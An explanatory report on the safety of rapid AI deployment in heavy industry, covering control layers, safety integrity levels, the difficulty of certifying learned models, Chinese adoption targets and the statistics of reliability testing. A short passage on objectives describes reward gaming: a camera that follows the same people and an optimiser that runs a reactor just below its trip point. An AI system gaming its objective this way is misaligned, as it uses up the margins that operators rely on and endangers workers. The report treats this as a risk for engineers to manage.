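# Safety risks of rapid, large-scale AI deployment in heavy industry

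## How AI enters an industrial plant and what already keeps the plant safe

Heavy industry produces chemicals, steel, cement, coal and electricity in bulk and moves freight through ports and large warehouses. Its equipment can crush, burn or poison people, so for decades engineers have run it with automatic controls and added separate equipment to stop it when those controls fail. Engineers have also used statistical models and machine learning in this work for years. Language models and software agents that rely on them followed after 2023, and governments, especially China's, now want firms to install AI across whole industries within a few years.

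Most of the AI that firms are installing does useful work but makes mistakes often enough that a person or another machine has to check it. Whether a mistake hurts anyone depends on where in the plant the AI is used and on the safeguards between its output and the moving parts.

### Up through the control layers

A resin plant, for example, might react two liquids in a heated steel vessel and use cooling water to carry away the heat the reaction gives off. The resin goes into drums, a robot stacks the drums on pallets, and driverless trucks take the pallets into a warehouse. The computers and devices that monitor or control all this are called operational technology (OT), as opposed to office IT, and engineers usually draw them as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance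 from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad, lists typical uses of AI at each level. Predictive models are the main type used at the operating levels, while language models are mostly used in the offices.

The bottom level consists of sensors and valves, including the reactor's thermometer, the flow meters, the cooling valve and the camera over the drum line. Hardly any AI runs at this level, but the sensors supply the training data for the models higher up, so a thermometer that reads two degrees low corrupts every model trained on its readings.

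Next are the local controllers, small industrial computers that do jobs such as reading the reactor temperature many times a second and adjusting the cooling valve. They almost always follow fixed logic that an engineer wrote, but some newer ones also run small pre-trained models, for instance to spot abnormal vibration in a pump or to balance load between machines. Nobody can approve a valve movement several times a second, so a model whose output feeds the control loop at this level acts without human approval. So do the models on board the driverless trucks, which have to recognise a pallet or a person while the truck is moving.

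In the control room, operators watch the process on supervisory screens. A model typically looks for early signs of a fault and raises an alert, and the operator decides what to do. Other models work out better settings. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language-model agents in manufacturing, describes software that recommends process parameters such as welding current or moulding temperature and can also adjust them in a closed loop. The same prediction may lead to a recommendation or an automatic adjustment, depending on whether an engineer has connected the output to a screen or to the setpoint, the controller's target value.

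Site-wide systems plan production and maintenance. For example, a model uses months of stored data to predict that a pump bearing will soon fail, and a planner books the repair. Industrial agents also operate at this level. These are software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions in a plant, such as rescheduling a line or changing a setpoint. When a rush order arrives or a machine breaks down, an agent like those Ren and colleagues describe draws up a new schedule and sends it to the production system. Depending on the plant, the agent acts either after approval or on its own within set limits.

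In the business systems at the top, language models summarise documents, compare suppliers and draft work orders, often using data exported from the plant. Some act without human approval because a mistake there, such as a wrong email, doesn't directly move a valve. They can still affect the plant floor indirectly. For example, a technician might be given a summary of a maintenance manual that leaves out a step.

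In their survey, Ren and colleagues sort industrial agents into five levels, from assistants that fetch documents to agents that would improve their own strategies from experience. At the middle level, where an agent can diagnose complex equipment or plan a process, people generally still confirm safety-critical operations. The survey finds that industrial use is at an early stage, with many applications following predefined workflows. In the architecture they propose, commands to physical equipment still pass through the existing control logic and interlocks, devices that block an action while some condition is unsafe. For example, if an agent requests a reactor temperature of 95°C and the controller's limit is 90°C, the controller sets it to 90°C.

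### What a system can do and how seldom it fails

In this setting, mid-capability AI means models below the frontier that do useful work but need checking: vision and prediction models, open-weight language models that a firm has fine-tuned on its own data, and simple agents. The label describes what a system can do at its best, but safety depends much more on reliability, or how rarely the system fails. A capable model can easily be unreliable. For example, it may diagnose a fault that has puzzled the maintenance crew for a week and then confuse two valves the next day.

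Suppose a camera model checks the reactor's pipe joints for leaks once a minute and is right 99.9 per cent of the time. It makes 1,440 judgements a day, of which between one and two are wrong on average. Many of these errors will be harmless false alarms, and errors on successive images tend to come in runs, so the number of separate mistakes is smaller. Even at this accuracy, which would be a good result on most tests, the plant still has an error to catch most days.

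Ren and colleagues list reliability as one of five obstacles to industrial agents, because the underlying models are probabilistic and their outputs vary. A bad answer is often tolerable in general-purpose software, but in a plant it can damage equipment or halt production unless it is checked before anyone acts on it.

### Protection that works without AI

Safety engineers prefer to reduce risk in a set order, described in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of a technical report by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. Designers first try to remove the hazard, for example by choosing a less reactive liquid. They then add guards and protective devices, and rely on instructions to users last.

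The stacking robot's physical safeguards work regardless of how capable its software is. A fence surrounds the robot, and opening the gate trips a switch that cuts the robot's power and stops the arm. During repairs, workers use a procedure called lockout, in which each worker hangs a personal padlock on the isolating switch so that nobody can restore power until the last padlock comes off.

Driverless trucks and robots that share space with people need safeguards other than fences. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the methods in current robot standards. In speed and separation monitoring, scanners measure the distance to the nearest person, and the machine slows or stops as that person gets closer. Power and force limiting caps how hard the machine can push. The distance at which a scanner must detect someone depends on how long the machine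 takes to stop. If a person walks towards a machine at 1.6 metres a second and it needs half a second to stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the scanner must detect them from further away than that. These methods assume that stopping a machine makes it safe, but a two-legged robot may fall over when its power goes off, and no dedicated, harmonised standard yet covers how an industrial humanoid should stop.

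*Safety Life Cycle Per IEC ISA 61511 1* (2017), a set of training slides from the control-system maker Honeywell, shows a reactor's sequence of protections as a rising line. While the temperature stays in its normal band, the ordinary controls handle it. If it climbs past the alarm level, an operator acts. If it passes the trip level, a safety instrumented system shuts the process down. Beyond that, only mechanical devices such as a relief valve remain.

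A safety instrumented system is a separate protection system that brings a process to a safe state when the process crosses a limit, whatever the main controls are doing. In the resin plant it might consist of a second thermometer, a simple logic unit and a valve that cuts off one of the liquids. The first edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for these systems, required enough separation that the main controls could not compromise them (IEC, 2003). Once tripped, the system normally holds the safe state until someone resets it. Operators also have a manual stop that does not run through the system's logic, and switches that bypass the system need a key or a password.

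Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. Its central measure is the safety integrity level (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 for how rarely a protection function may fail. For equipment that acts only when needed, the grade limits the share of demands on which it may fail. A demand occurs when normal control has failed to keep the process within limits and the protection system has to act.

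| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour, for continuous functions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ |

The component maker Pepperl+Fuchs describes the first band as at most one dangerous failure in ten demands. HSE, the British safety regulator, uses the per-demand figure when the function has to act no more than once a year and the hourly figure when it acts more often or continuously. The two columns correspond because a year has roughly 10,000 hours.

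For a safety function that acts rarely, the expected frequency of an accident is the demand rate multiplied by the probability of failure on demand. IEC 61511 does not let engineers assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in eleven years. The standard has changed since 2003, and IEC (2026) lists a 2016 edition with a 2017 amendment, but the engineering consultancy Kenexis still treats this limit as in force and as a frequent cause of argument in risk reviews. If a reactor's controls fail at that rate and the worst permissible SIL 2 system protects it, the protection fails when needed about once in 1,100 years.

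An optimiser could then save energy by running the reactor hotter, nearer the trip point. If the trip had to act once a year as a result, the same protection system, with no faults, would fail to stop an overheating reactor about once in a hundred years. The plant would need a SIL 3 system to get back to the earlier figure. If demands came more than once a year, the multiplication would no longer be valid and engineers would have to use the hourly column. An AI system can therefore make a plant more dangerous by raising the demand rate, even if the protection equipment is unchanged, or safer by catching disturbances early and lowering that rate.

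Ordinary model accuracy falls far short of these numbers. Even if only one in a thousand of the leak camera's errors were dangerous, its dangerous failure rate would still be about six times the 10⁻⁵ floor for an ordinary control system.

The multiplication also assumes that control and protection fail independently. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables many units at once, and IEC requires engineers to look for such faults between the layers. If the optimiser and the trip relied on the same thermometer and it read too low, the fault that led the optimiser to overheat the reactor would also keep the trip from acting.

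### Why learned models are hard to certify

Plants face commercial pressure to bring AI closer to the protection layer. The survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) notes that overly cautious stops reduce output, and that researchers hope to avoid them with better sensing and reasoning about safety. But functional safety depends on a chain of written evidence, and learned models break that chain in several places.

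Conventional safety software starts from a specification. An engineer writes that a valve must close above 120°C, a programmer implements that requirement, and a tester checks it. A trained model has training data in place of a specification. The Bureau of Indian Standards text treats this as a significant problem for verification, because nobody can trace a behaviour back to a requirement. The data also contain the fewest examples of the situations where protection matters most. Runaway reactions are rare, so a model is trained on thousands of hours of normal operation for every minute of emergency, and further training on common cases can make it worse at handling rare ones.

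Engineers also cannot fix a neural network's hazards one at a time, as they usually can in ordinary software by adding a safeguard and testing it separately. If they add training images of steam so that the leak camera stops confusing steam with solvent vapour, the camera may also start to judge fog, or vapour at night, differently. Tests based on a program's structure do not help much either, because a neural network's structure does not correspond to the structure of the problem.

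Drift is the loss of a model's accuracy as the plant departs from the data the model was trained on. A replacement sensor with a slightly different voltage can cause it, as can a change of season. Drift can also occur when the inputs stay the same. If a machine runs faster than before, for example, a distance that the model was trained to classify as safe is no longer safe. The usual remedy is to retrain the model, but this changes its behaviour and weakens the evidence from earlier tests, so the model has to be tested again. Standards are a further problem when the vendor runs the model remotely. *Towards Efficient and Secure Cloud-Assisted Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, finds that none of the main standards was written for control loops that pass through the cloud, and that fitting updates and fallback controls to SILs remains unsolved.

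Standards bodies have responded by sorting AI according to its use and how well engineers can verify it. In the scheme that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted, a model that decides when to trip the reactor is inside the safety function. The energy optimiser is outside the safety function but can affect it by changing the demand rate. A purchasing assistant on a properly isolated network has no effect on it. For verification, Class I technology, such as a simple formula whose parameters an engineer can read, fits existing standards. Class II needs extra methods, and for Class III no adequate methods are known. Deep learning models tend to fall in Class II or III. The lack of methods for Class III also applies to models that only influence a safety function, so moving an opaque optimiser out of the trip system is not enough to show that it is acceptable.

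An older IEC rule, from 2003, ruled out artificial intelligence altogether on one route to approval, in which engineers justify a programmable logic unit for SIL 2 by its record in earlier use. The third edition of the general standard IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), is nearly ready, and voting on it closed on 13 November 2026. The draft that BSI, the British standards body, put out for comment under the same title covers Class I software, and Class II only together with a companion specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A SIL can apply to the hardware that runs a model of any class, so a buyer who sees a SIL rating on an "AI safety computer" should ask whether it covers the model or only the electronics. Part of the companion specification, the worked examples in ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety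 and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

Another approach is to argue separately that each system is safe. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) builds on a method called AMLAS, in which developers assemble an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for every stage from data to deployment. The argument holds only for the system and surroundings it describes, so the method suits a system built for one reactor better than a product that a vendor ships to unfamiliar plants.

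Even a perfectly verified model may optimise for the wrong objective. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives the example of a camera system rewarded for detecting people, which scores well by following the same people around and can miss a critical event elsewhere. In the resin plant, an optimiser scored on output per hour could run the process just below the trip temperature. This would break no written limit, but it would use up the margin the protection engineers had relied on.

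An alignment practice is any method for keeping an AI system's behaviour to what its operators and the people affected intend, including training, limits on action, testing and monitoring. For the optimiser, engineers could lower its score for running close to the trip point, cap the setpoints it may request, or test it on replays of past upsets before connecting it. They could also count trips and compare them with the assumed demand rate, which IEC already requires the designers of a safety instrumented system to record. If the designers assumed one demand in ten years and the reactor trips twice in its first winter with the optimiser, the plant has a reason to disconnect it.

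## Government adoption targets and what has been installed

Firms decide whether to connect an optimiser to a reactor they run, but governments increasingly influence how many do so and how soon. China's government has set numerical targets and dates. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published opinions on an initiative called "AI Plus". Such opinions set a direction, which ministries and provinces then turn into their own plans.

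### A penetration rate without a population

The best-known target in the State Council's opinions (2025) is for the penetration rate of "new generation smart terminal devices" and intelligent agents to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A penetration rate is the share of a population of users, firms or devices that has a technology. The State Council does not name the population, so the figure has no definite meaning.

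A penetration rate can differ greatly depending on whether it counts devices or factories. Suppose a district has ten factories with 1,000 controllers in total, and one large factory has 700 of them. If that factory puts AI into all its controllers and the other nine install none, the penetration rate is 70 per cent of devices but 10 per cent of factories.

It is also unclear which products count. The Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), follows the words for terminals and agents with 等, roughly "and so on", so other applications could count too. Elsewhere, it lists connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, smart home devices and wearables as examples of new-generation terminals. China could get most of the way to 70 per cent as people replace their phones, even if little changes in its steelworks.

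Some press reports supplied their own base for the target percentage. Digital Watch's *China sets 10-year targets for mass AI adoption* reported that 70 per cent of China's population should use AI by 2027, or nearly a billion people by its calculation. China Daily's summary on the Chinese government's English website, *China issues guideline to accelerate 'AI Plus' integration across key sectors* (2025), refers only to terminals and agents. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* notes that there is no guidance on how to measure penetration.

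Chinese planners have defined such rates before. The Beijing Municipal Government's *5G 应用发展主要指标* ("main indicators for 5G application development"), an annex of national 5G indicators, gives a formula for each one. The industrial rate is the share of China's large industrial firms, as classified by the National Bureau of Statistics, that use 5G in production or operations, and the target is 35 per cent. The separate rate for individual users is a share of the national population. Anyone with the underlying counts can check whether China met either target, which is not possible for "AI Plus".

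Rebecca Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, reads the percentages as signals of where Beijing wants officials and firms to focus. The World Economic Forum's *Inside China's Industrial Transformation* (2026), written with a research institute of the state-owned China Southern Power Grid, similarly describes China's industrial policies as guideposts rather than mandatory directives. Still, the United States Studies Centre thinks the tight timeline gives institutions across China a reason to start AI projects at once.

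### What the manufacturing plan counts

In January 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other agencies posted the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026). By 2027 they want manufacturers to make deep use of three to five general-purpose large models, and specialised models to cover every sector. They also want 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 high-quality datasets, 500 typical application scenarios and 1,000 benchmark enterprises (firms that officials select as examples for others).

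Officials can count all of these without visiting many factories. An agent adds one to the total whether ten thousand plants use it or a single plant tried it for a month, so the targets are a poor guide to how many installations to expect. The target of three to five general models may matter most for safety. If much of China's industrial software comes to depend on them, a flaw in one could lead to a common-cause failure across many plants. MIIT also encourages small models for niche settings, which would reduce this dependence as long as developers don't derive them from the same few large ones.

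An appendix describes what MIIT wants AI to do in each industry, and much of it involves controlling machinery. MIIT wants machine tools to progress from "real-time perception" through autonomous learning and decision-making to "closed-loop execution". For example, a model might detect that a cutting tool is wearing out, choose a new speed and apply it without anyone's approval. If the model also keeps learning while in use, its original tests soon go out of date. MIIT also wants AI to adjust steelmaking processes in real time and improve the control of cement kilns. It is seeking benchmark production lines for humanoid robots too, although there is still no dedicated standard for how these robots should stop.

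The second appendix, which advises individual firms, is more cautious. It recommends that they start using AI in business management and design, then bring it into production in phases. It also recommends choosing mature products and testing each model in the actual production environment. For production uses, MIIT suggests tracking how often a model fails to warn and how often it raises a false alarm, along with output measures such as the share of products that pass inspection. Both error rates matter for the leak camera in the resin plant, but MIIT sets no limit on either. A firm could follow the advice, record that its camera misses one leak in five, and keep using it.

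The incentives go to developers and early adopters. MIIT encourages local governments to issue "compute vouchers" and "model vouchers", which lower the cost of processing time and models. It asks leading firms and centrally owned state enterprises to adopt AI first and provide large sites for trials, and it plans to use a national AI investment fund to attract private money. It names no voucher for hazard studies or for checking whether an existing trip system can cope with a new demand rate. A small manufacturer with a fixed budget may therefore struggle to pay for the engineering around a model, even if the model is cheap.

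### Safety without a number

Items 18 and 19 of the manufacturing plan deal with 安全, a Chinese word that covers both safety from accidents and security against deliberate harm. Item 18 focuses more on security. It calls for work on detecting deepfakes, protecting training data and recognising adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a model. Under the same item, developers are also meant to make AI easier to explain and less prone to hallucinating, or confidently stating things that are false.

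Item 19 is more relevant to accidents. Authorities are to develop standards for grading and evaluating AI and for responding to emergencies, monitor risks, and write guidelines for reporting and sharing risk information. Reporting could be especially valuable because a resin plant in one province could learn that the optimiser it uses had nearly overheated a reactor in another. But MIIT gives no deadline for this work, while the agents and the benchmark firms are due by 2027.

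The plan contains no numerical safety target in its main text or two appendices. MIIT sets no accident rate, no ceiling on dangerous failures, and no share of installations that must pass an assessment. The "AI Plus" opinions contain no such targets either. Accidents come up mainly as something AI will help prevent, for example by warning of production risks or spotting dangerous behaviour in food factories. The Ministry of Emergency Management, which oversees workplace safety in China, is not among the eight agencies that issued the manufacturing plan.

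Existing safety law still applies to a factory that installs AI, even without a safety target. But the lack of a target affects what officials can report. A provincial department can show its superiors how many agents and benchmark firms it has produced, but it has no comparable figure for safety under these plans.

The State Council also wants better systems for managing "trial-and-error and fault tolerance" in AI applications. In a policy document, "fault tolerance" probably means leniency when a trial fails rather than equipment that keeps working after a fault. Such leniency might make firms readier to report mistakes, and it is sensible for a scheduling assistant, where a bad plan wastes an afternoon. There is far less room for trial and error with a reactor, but the State Council does not distinguish between the two uses.

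### Energy and transport

Two weeks after "AI Plus", China's economic planning agency (the NDRC) and its energy regulator (the National Energy Administration) published an energy plan, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). It set 2027 targets of at least five specialised large models, at least ten demonstration projects, 100 application scenarios and 100 technical standards. The subjects named for the standards are data governance, linking different kinds of computing hardware, and the design of typical uses, and do not include safety.

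Several of the scenarios reduce people's role in normal operation. Oil and gas pipelines are to move to "black screen" control, a Chinese term for automation that normally needs little or no human input. This leaves the operator with little to do until something goes wrong. Nuclear plants are to improve one-button startup and shutdown, and coal mines are to operate routinely with few or no people underground. For refineries, the NDRC and National Energy Administration expect AI to reduce process fluctuations and make safety incidents less likely. A steadier process would lower the demand rate, but the agencies set no figure for the reduction in incidents.

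In November 2025 the energy regulator asked provincial governments and state-owned enterprises to propose pilots. Dialogue Earth's *China seeks scalable AI models for its power sector* reports that shortlisted projects could receive state funding and may eventually help shape industry standards. Firms that have run a system know things about it that a standards committee may not, but they also benefit from standards their own products already meet.

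In April 2026, the NDRC and three other agencies issued a further plan, the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy*. According to the trade site Seetao, the plan contains 29 tasks, and Liu Deshun, the energy regulator's chief engineer, expects the sector to expand from pilots to large-scale application between 2026 and 2030.

Seven Chinese government bodies issued opinions on AI in transport in September 2025, according to *China Releases Roadmap to Integrate AI into the Transport Sector* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. The bodies want extensive use of AI in typical transport settings by 2027 and throughout the sector by 2030, but they give no percentages. According to GMT8 Press (2025), they also call for a system to monitor the technology, evaluate its safety, warn of risks and respond to emergencies.

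The Ministry of Transport's later guide, *“人工智能+交通运输”典型应用场景建设指引（第一批）*, gives the first batch of recommended uses. They include convoys of self-driving lorries on motorways, and equipment that automatically grabs, positions and loads coal, grain and containers so that freight yards can work around the clock. The guide also supports testing self-driving vehicles first in simulation, then on closed sites and finally on real roads. AI would generate rare and extreme situations for these tests, which addresses the shortage of emergency examples in ordinary training data. This is a more concrete safety measure than anything in items 18 and 19, but the ministry only encourages it and does not require it.

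The Ministry of Transport has so far highlighted more modest uses. Its December 2025 list of model cases, *综合交通运输大模型智能体创新应用典型案例（第一批）* (2025), includes agents that detect faults in metro components, inspect ships' engine rooms and analyse traffic on regional road networks. The ministry has also approved three national pilot bases, in Xiamen, Qingdao and Mianyang, to bring more such agents into use, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026).

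### From Beijing to the factory

Provinces turn the national targets into quotas. The Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu Issues Implementation Plan for “Artificial Intelligence + Manufacturing”* (2026) sets targets of about 100 high-level industrial agents by 2027, a tenth of the national figure, and at least 100 benchmark applications. It also sets a target of about 100 high-quality datasets, equal to MIIT's target for the whole country. If other provinces are as ambitious, China will exceed the national dataset target many times over, and officials will have to decide which datasets count as high-quality.

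Jiangsu also sets targets for individual factories, which it sorts into tiers. About 5,000 factories at the advanced level should use AI in more than 20 per cent of their scenarios, such as quality inspection or production scheduling, and about 100 at the higher excellence level should use it in more than 50 per cent. Unlike the national penetration rate, this measure has a recognisable denominator, but it counts every scenario equally. A factory with 20 scenarios could pass 50 per cent by adding AI to 11 of them in design, sales and planning. Another could reach the same figure by connecting models to its furnaces and cranes, which would affect its workers very differently.

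Every industrial firm above a set size is also due to receive an "AI + Manufacturing" diagnostic by 2027. Suzhou Industrial Park, a large zone in Jiangsu, has already given more than 1,000 firms similar free diagnostics on intelligent manufacturing, with recommendations tailored to each firm's industry and production process, according to the World Economic Forum. Advisers could also check for hazards while they are in the plant, but the Jiangsu Provincial Government does not mention safety in its summary of the plan.

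Shanghai pays firms directly. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing* (2026) lists maximum payments for a range of projects, including these:

| Supported activity | Maximum, million yuan |
|---|---|
| Renting computing power for industrial models and agents | 40 |
| Developing industry-specific models or agents | 20 |
| Becoming a demonstration firm that uses AI extensively | 20 |
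| Giving machine tools and robots better autonomous decision-making | 20 |
| Building pilot-scale test facilities for AI in manufacturing | 20 |
| Using AI-controlled robots in real factories | 10 |
| Developing security products for industrial models and agents | 10 |
| Using another company's large model | 5 |

Twenty million yuan is about $2.95 million. Shanghai is willing to fund testing and security as well as adoption, though these figures are maximums and don't show how much the city will spend on each. A firm qualifies for the payments by building, buying or using something, and none of them depends on its accident record. A manufacturer that installs an optimiser and disconnects it because it causes too many trips has probably made the right decision, but would find it harder to qualify as a demonstration firm.

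### The case for speed

Chinese officials' reasons for moving quickly include competition and timing. Seetao cites Yu Haibin of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, who describes AI as central to the contest between China and the United States for leadership in science and technology. In *China's digital push accelerates* (Li, 2026), the senior MIIT official Han Xia says that agents are entering a "strategic window for large-scale application" this year. The government's annual work report also called in March for faster use of terminals and agents, according to Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026).

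Arcesati notes that Beijing also expects AI to raise productivity and help the country cope with an ageing population. The State Council wants agents in jobs that are short of workers and in high-risk environments. The best safety argument for adoption is that it can take people out of dangerous work. If a robot inspects a high-radiation area, a person doesn't have to. Delay therefore leads to injuries too, because people keep doing that work in the meantime.

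However, the argument supports some installations much more than others. It applies to a driverless lorry in an open-pit mine, provided the lorry is safe around the people who remain, but not to an optimiser that runs a reactor hotter to save energy, because the optimiser doesn't remove any workers from the building. If a target combines the two, a province gets equal credit for either.

MIIT also expects products to improve through use, so it plans large-scale demonstrations that let firms upgrade their products repeatedly. Machine-learning systems improve with use only if someone records the failures and reports them to the developers. The benefits of rapid deployment therefore depend on the reporting guidelines in item 19, which have no set date.

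Arcesati has a different concern, that widespread adoption may not bring lasting gains because local governments are short of money and many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. She would rather judge the programme by output per worker in each industry than by the number of robots deployed. The United States Studies Centre considers China's record with ten-year industrial plans decent but imperfect, with strong results in electric vehicles and rail equipment and weaker ones in aviation and chips. Based on that record, a large expansion of industrial AI is likely, even if no one can verify whether adoption reaches 70 per cent.

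### What firms have installed

By the end of 2025, more than 30 per cent of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had adopted AI, according to MIIT figures reported by the state broadcaster CGTN. This is the most useful official count, and it covers a clearly defined group of firms, but "adopted" could mean anything from a chatbot in the sales office to a model that controls a furnace. If officials applied the 70 per cent target to these firms, the share would have to rise by up to 40 percentage points in two years.

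MIIT also reports that industrial agents covered more than 70 per cent of business scenarios in "pioneer-level" smart factories, the most advanced tier. This tier is too small to show that China has met its target. Yicai Global's *China Has Over 43,000 Smart Factories, Report Says* names five places that lead the country with two pioneer-level factories each, so there cannot be more than about 60 nationwide. These factories are also the most likely to have engineers who can tell when an agent is wrong, so they are a poor guide to what will happen in the other 43,000.

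The ministry also counts more than 6,000 specialised industrial models. This could mean that Chinese industry depends on a wide variety of systems, or that developers have fine-tuned a few open-weight models thousands of times. In the second case, a plant that replaced one model with another from the same family might keep the fault it was trying to remove.

Other large figures cover more than AI. The 43,000 smart factories reported by Yicai link their production equipment with industrial software, which they can do without AI. More than 32 per cent of those at the excellence level are in petroleum and chemicals, electrical machinery, and steel and non-ferrous metals. Xinhua's *China's manufacturing digital drive reaches mass adoption stage* (2026) cites a state research institute's finding that 89.6 per cent of major industrial firms had carried out digital retrofits by December 2025. China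 also has 470 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, according to the World Economic Forum, but many industrial robots repeat a fixed programme and need no AI.

These figures still matter because a firm with networked sensors and digital controls can add a model far more easily than one with paper logs. The number of such firms is set to grow. Xinhua's *China unveils plan to deepen integration of industrial internet, AI* (2026) describes an MIIT plan to upgrade industrial networks at 50,000 or more enterprises by 2028. Once equipment is on a network, a vendor can install or update a model remotely, and few practical obstacles to connecting a controller remain.

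CGTN describes a textile mill in Taicang where a central AI system monitors more than 500 looms and optimises 128 process parameters in real time. The mill's orders move 40 per cent faster and it uses less steam. The World Economic Forum reports that an AI X-ray system at the wheel maker CITIC Dicastal does 90 per cent of the inspection work that people used to do by eye. Both accounts cover selected, successful sites and report output, quality or cost, but not injuries, near misses or how often a person had to step in.

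The national counts have the same gap, because the resin plant would join the 30 per cent of adopters whether it bought a purchasing assistant or let an optimiser set the reactor temperature. To tell these uses apart, surveyors would have to ask each firm which equipment its models can control, who checks the models' output, what training those people have had, and whether the protection system trips more often than before. At CITIC Dicastal they would also have to ask what happened to the inspectors, who are best able to notice when the X-ray system starts to miss cracks.

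## What the arithmetic of scale and accident theory predict

The number of AI installations affects how long testing takes, how many accidents happen before someone fixes a fault, and how many plants can fail together. But even a complete count would not show how many people the installations will hurt. The calculations below use invented failure rates to illustrate the effects of scale. They leave out the harm that can follow when several small failures combine, a subject sociologists have long disputed.

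### How much testing is enough

Suppose the vision model on a driverless warehouse truck must fail dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. For a function that works continuously, that is where SIL 2 ends and SIL 3 begins. If the failure rate is constant at λ per hour, the probability of seeing no failures in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95 per cent confidence, the test must be so long that a truck exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

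e^(−T/10,000,000) = 0.05, which gives T ≈ 30 million hours

One truck running day and night would need about 3,400 years to complete 30 million hours of testing. A fleet of 7,500 trucks could finish in a year if each ran for 4,000 hours, or about two shifts every working day. A single dangerous failure during the test raises the requirement to about 47 million hours. Even a truck ten times safer than the limit has about a one-in-four chance of at least one such failure in the first 30 million hours.

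The calculation is valid only if every truck runs the same software, failures are independent, testers notice every dangerous failure, and the test resembles real use. Real use varies a lot between sites. Suppose a truck fails once in 10 million hours indoors but once in 100,000 hours in rain. A fleet that spends 1 per cent of its time in rain averages one failure in about 5 million hours, while port trucks that spend half their time in rain fail 25 times as often. Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, proposes pooling a fleet's data on each driving condition, then applying it to each vehicle's mix of conditions.

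It is also doubtful that trials are independent. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, warns that 2,000 related responses from a language model can carry far less information than 2,000 independent trials. Poor records can also mislead assessors. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied failure logs that don't distinguish missed hazards from false alarms. They found that such logs can dangerously overstate the software's safety, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

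Aviation engineers encountered the limits of testing decades ago. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers software allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies under test at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

They also checked whether programmers could reach the target sooner by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent as programmers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The search would take so long because the bugs that cause frequent failures are found early,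 and the remaining ones rarely cause a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about tests, redundancy and good engineering practice, even in combination, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They held the same view in their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Faster computers had made huge simulated tests practical, but confidence in the results depended on whether the simulator and the method of judging its results were right. They also found that engineers still disagreed about what following IEC 61508's recommended practices for a given safety integrity level (SIL) proves about the failure rate.

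Evidence from a system's design can reduce the testing needed to show that it is safe. According to Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, showing that a self-driving car is as safe as the average American driver takes 275 million miles without a death. That falls to 69 million if engineers are already 90 per cent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than the target. Inspection and proof might give engineers such confidence in a small program that shuts down a reactor, but this is much harder to achieve for a neural network. A regulator could instead relax the target, which Littlewood and Strigini regard as a political decision about acceptable risk.

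### What an update does to the evidence

The 30 million hours are evidence about only one version of the software. If the vendor retrains the vision model every month and each version has to pass the full test, the test fleet must grow from 7,500 trucks to 90,000. For a language model, Zhao counts the system prompt, the documents it can retrieve, the filters and the routing of requests as part of the version, so a customer can invalidate the evidence without changing the model.

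Vendors naturally want to carry evidence over from the old version to the new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how much they can carry. Suppose an old trip system fails on one demand in 1,000, and an engineer is 99 per cent sure that the replacement is no worse. In the worst case, the remaining 1 per cent of doubt covers a replacement that fails every time. The expected probability of failure is then

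0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.011

which is eleven times worse and within the SIL 1 band. A few tests would rule out a replacement that always fails, but smaller defects take longer to rule out.

Littlewood and colleagues found that relying on the old record can make an assessor overconfident even when the new version is certain to be better. Suppose an assessor thinks the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail once in 100 demands. If it is imperfect, the update might reduce its failure rate to once in 1,000 demands. The new system then passes 1,000 tests. A fault that appears once in 100 demands would almost certainly have shown up, so an assessor who starts from the old beliefs concludes that the new system is nearly perfect. But a fault that appears once in 1,000 demands had a 37 per cent chance of staying hidden, and allowing for it makes the expected probability of failure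 about 600 times higher than the assessor's estimate.

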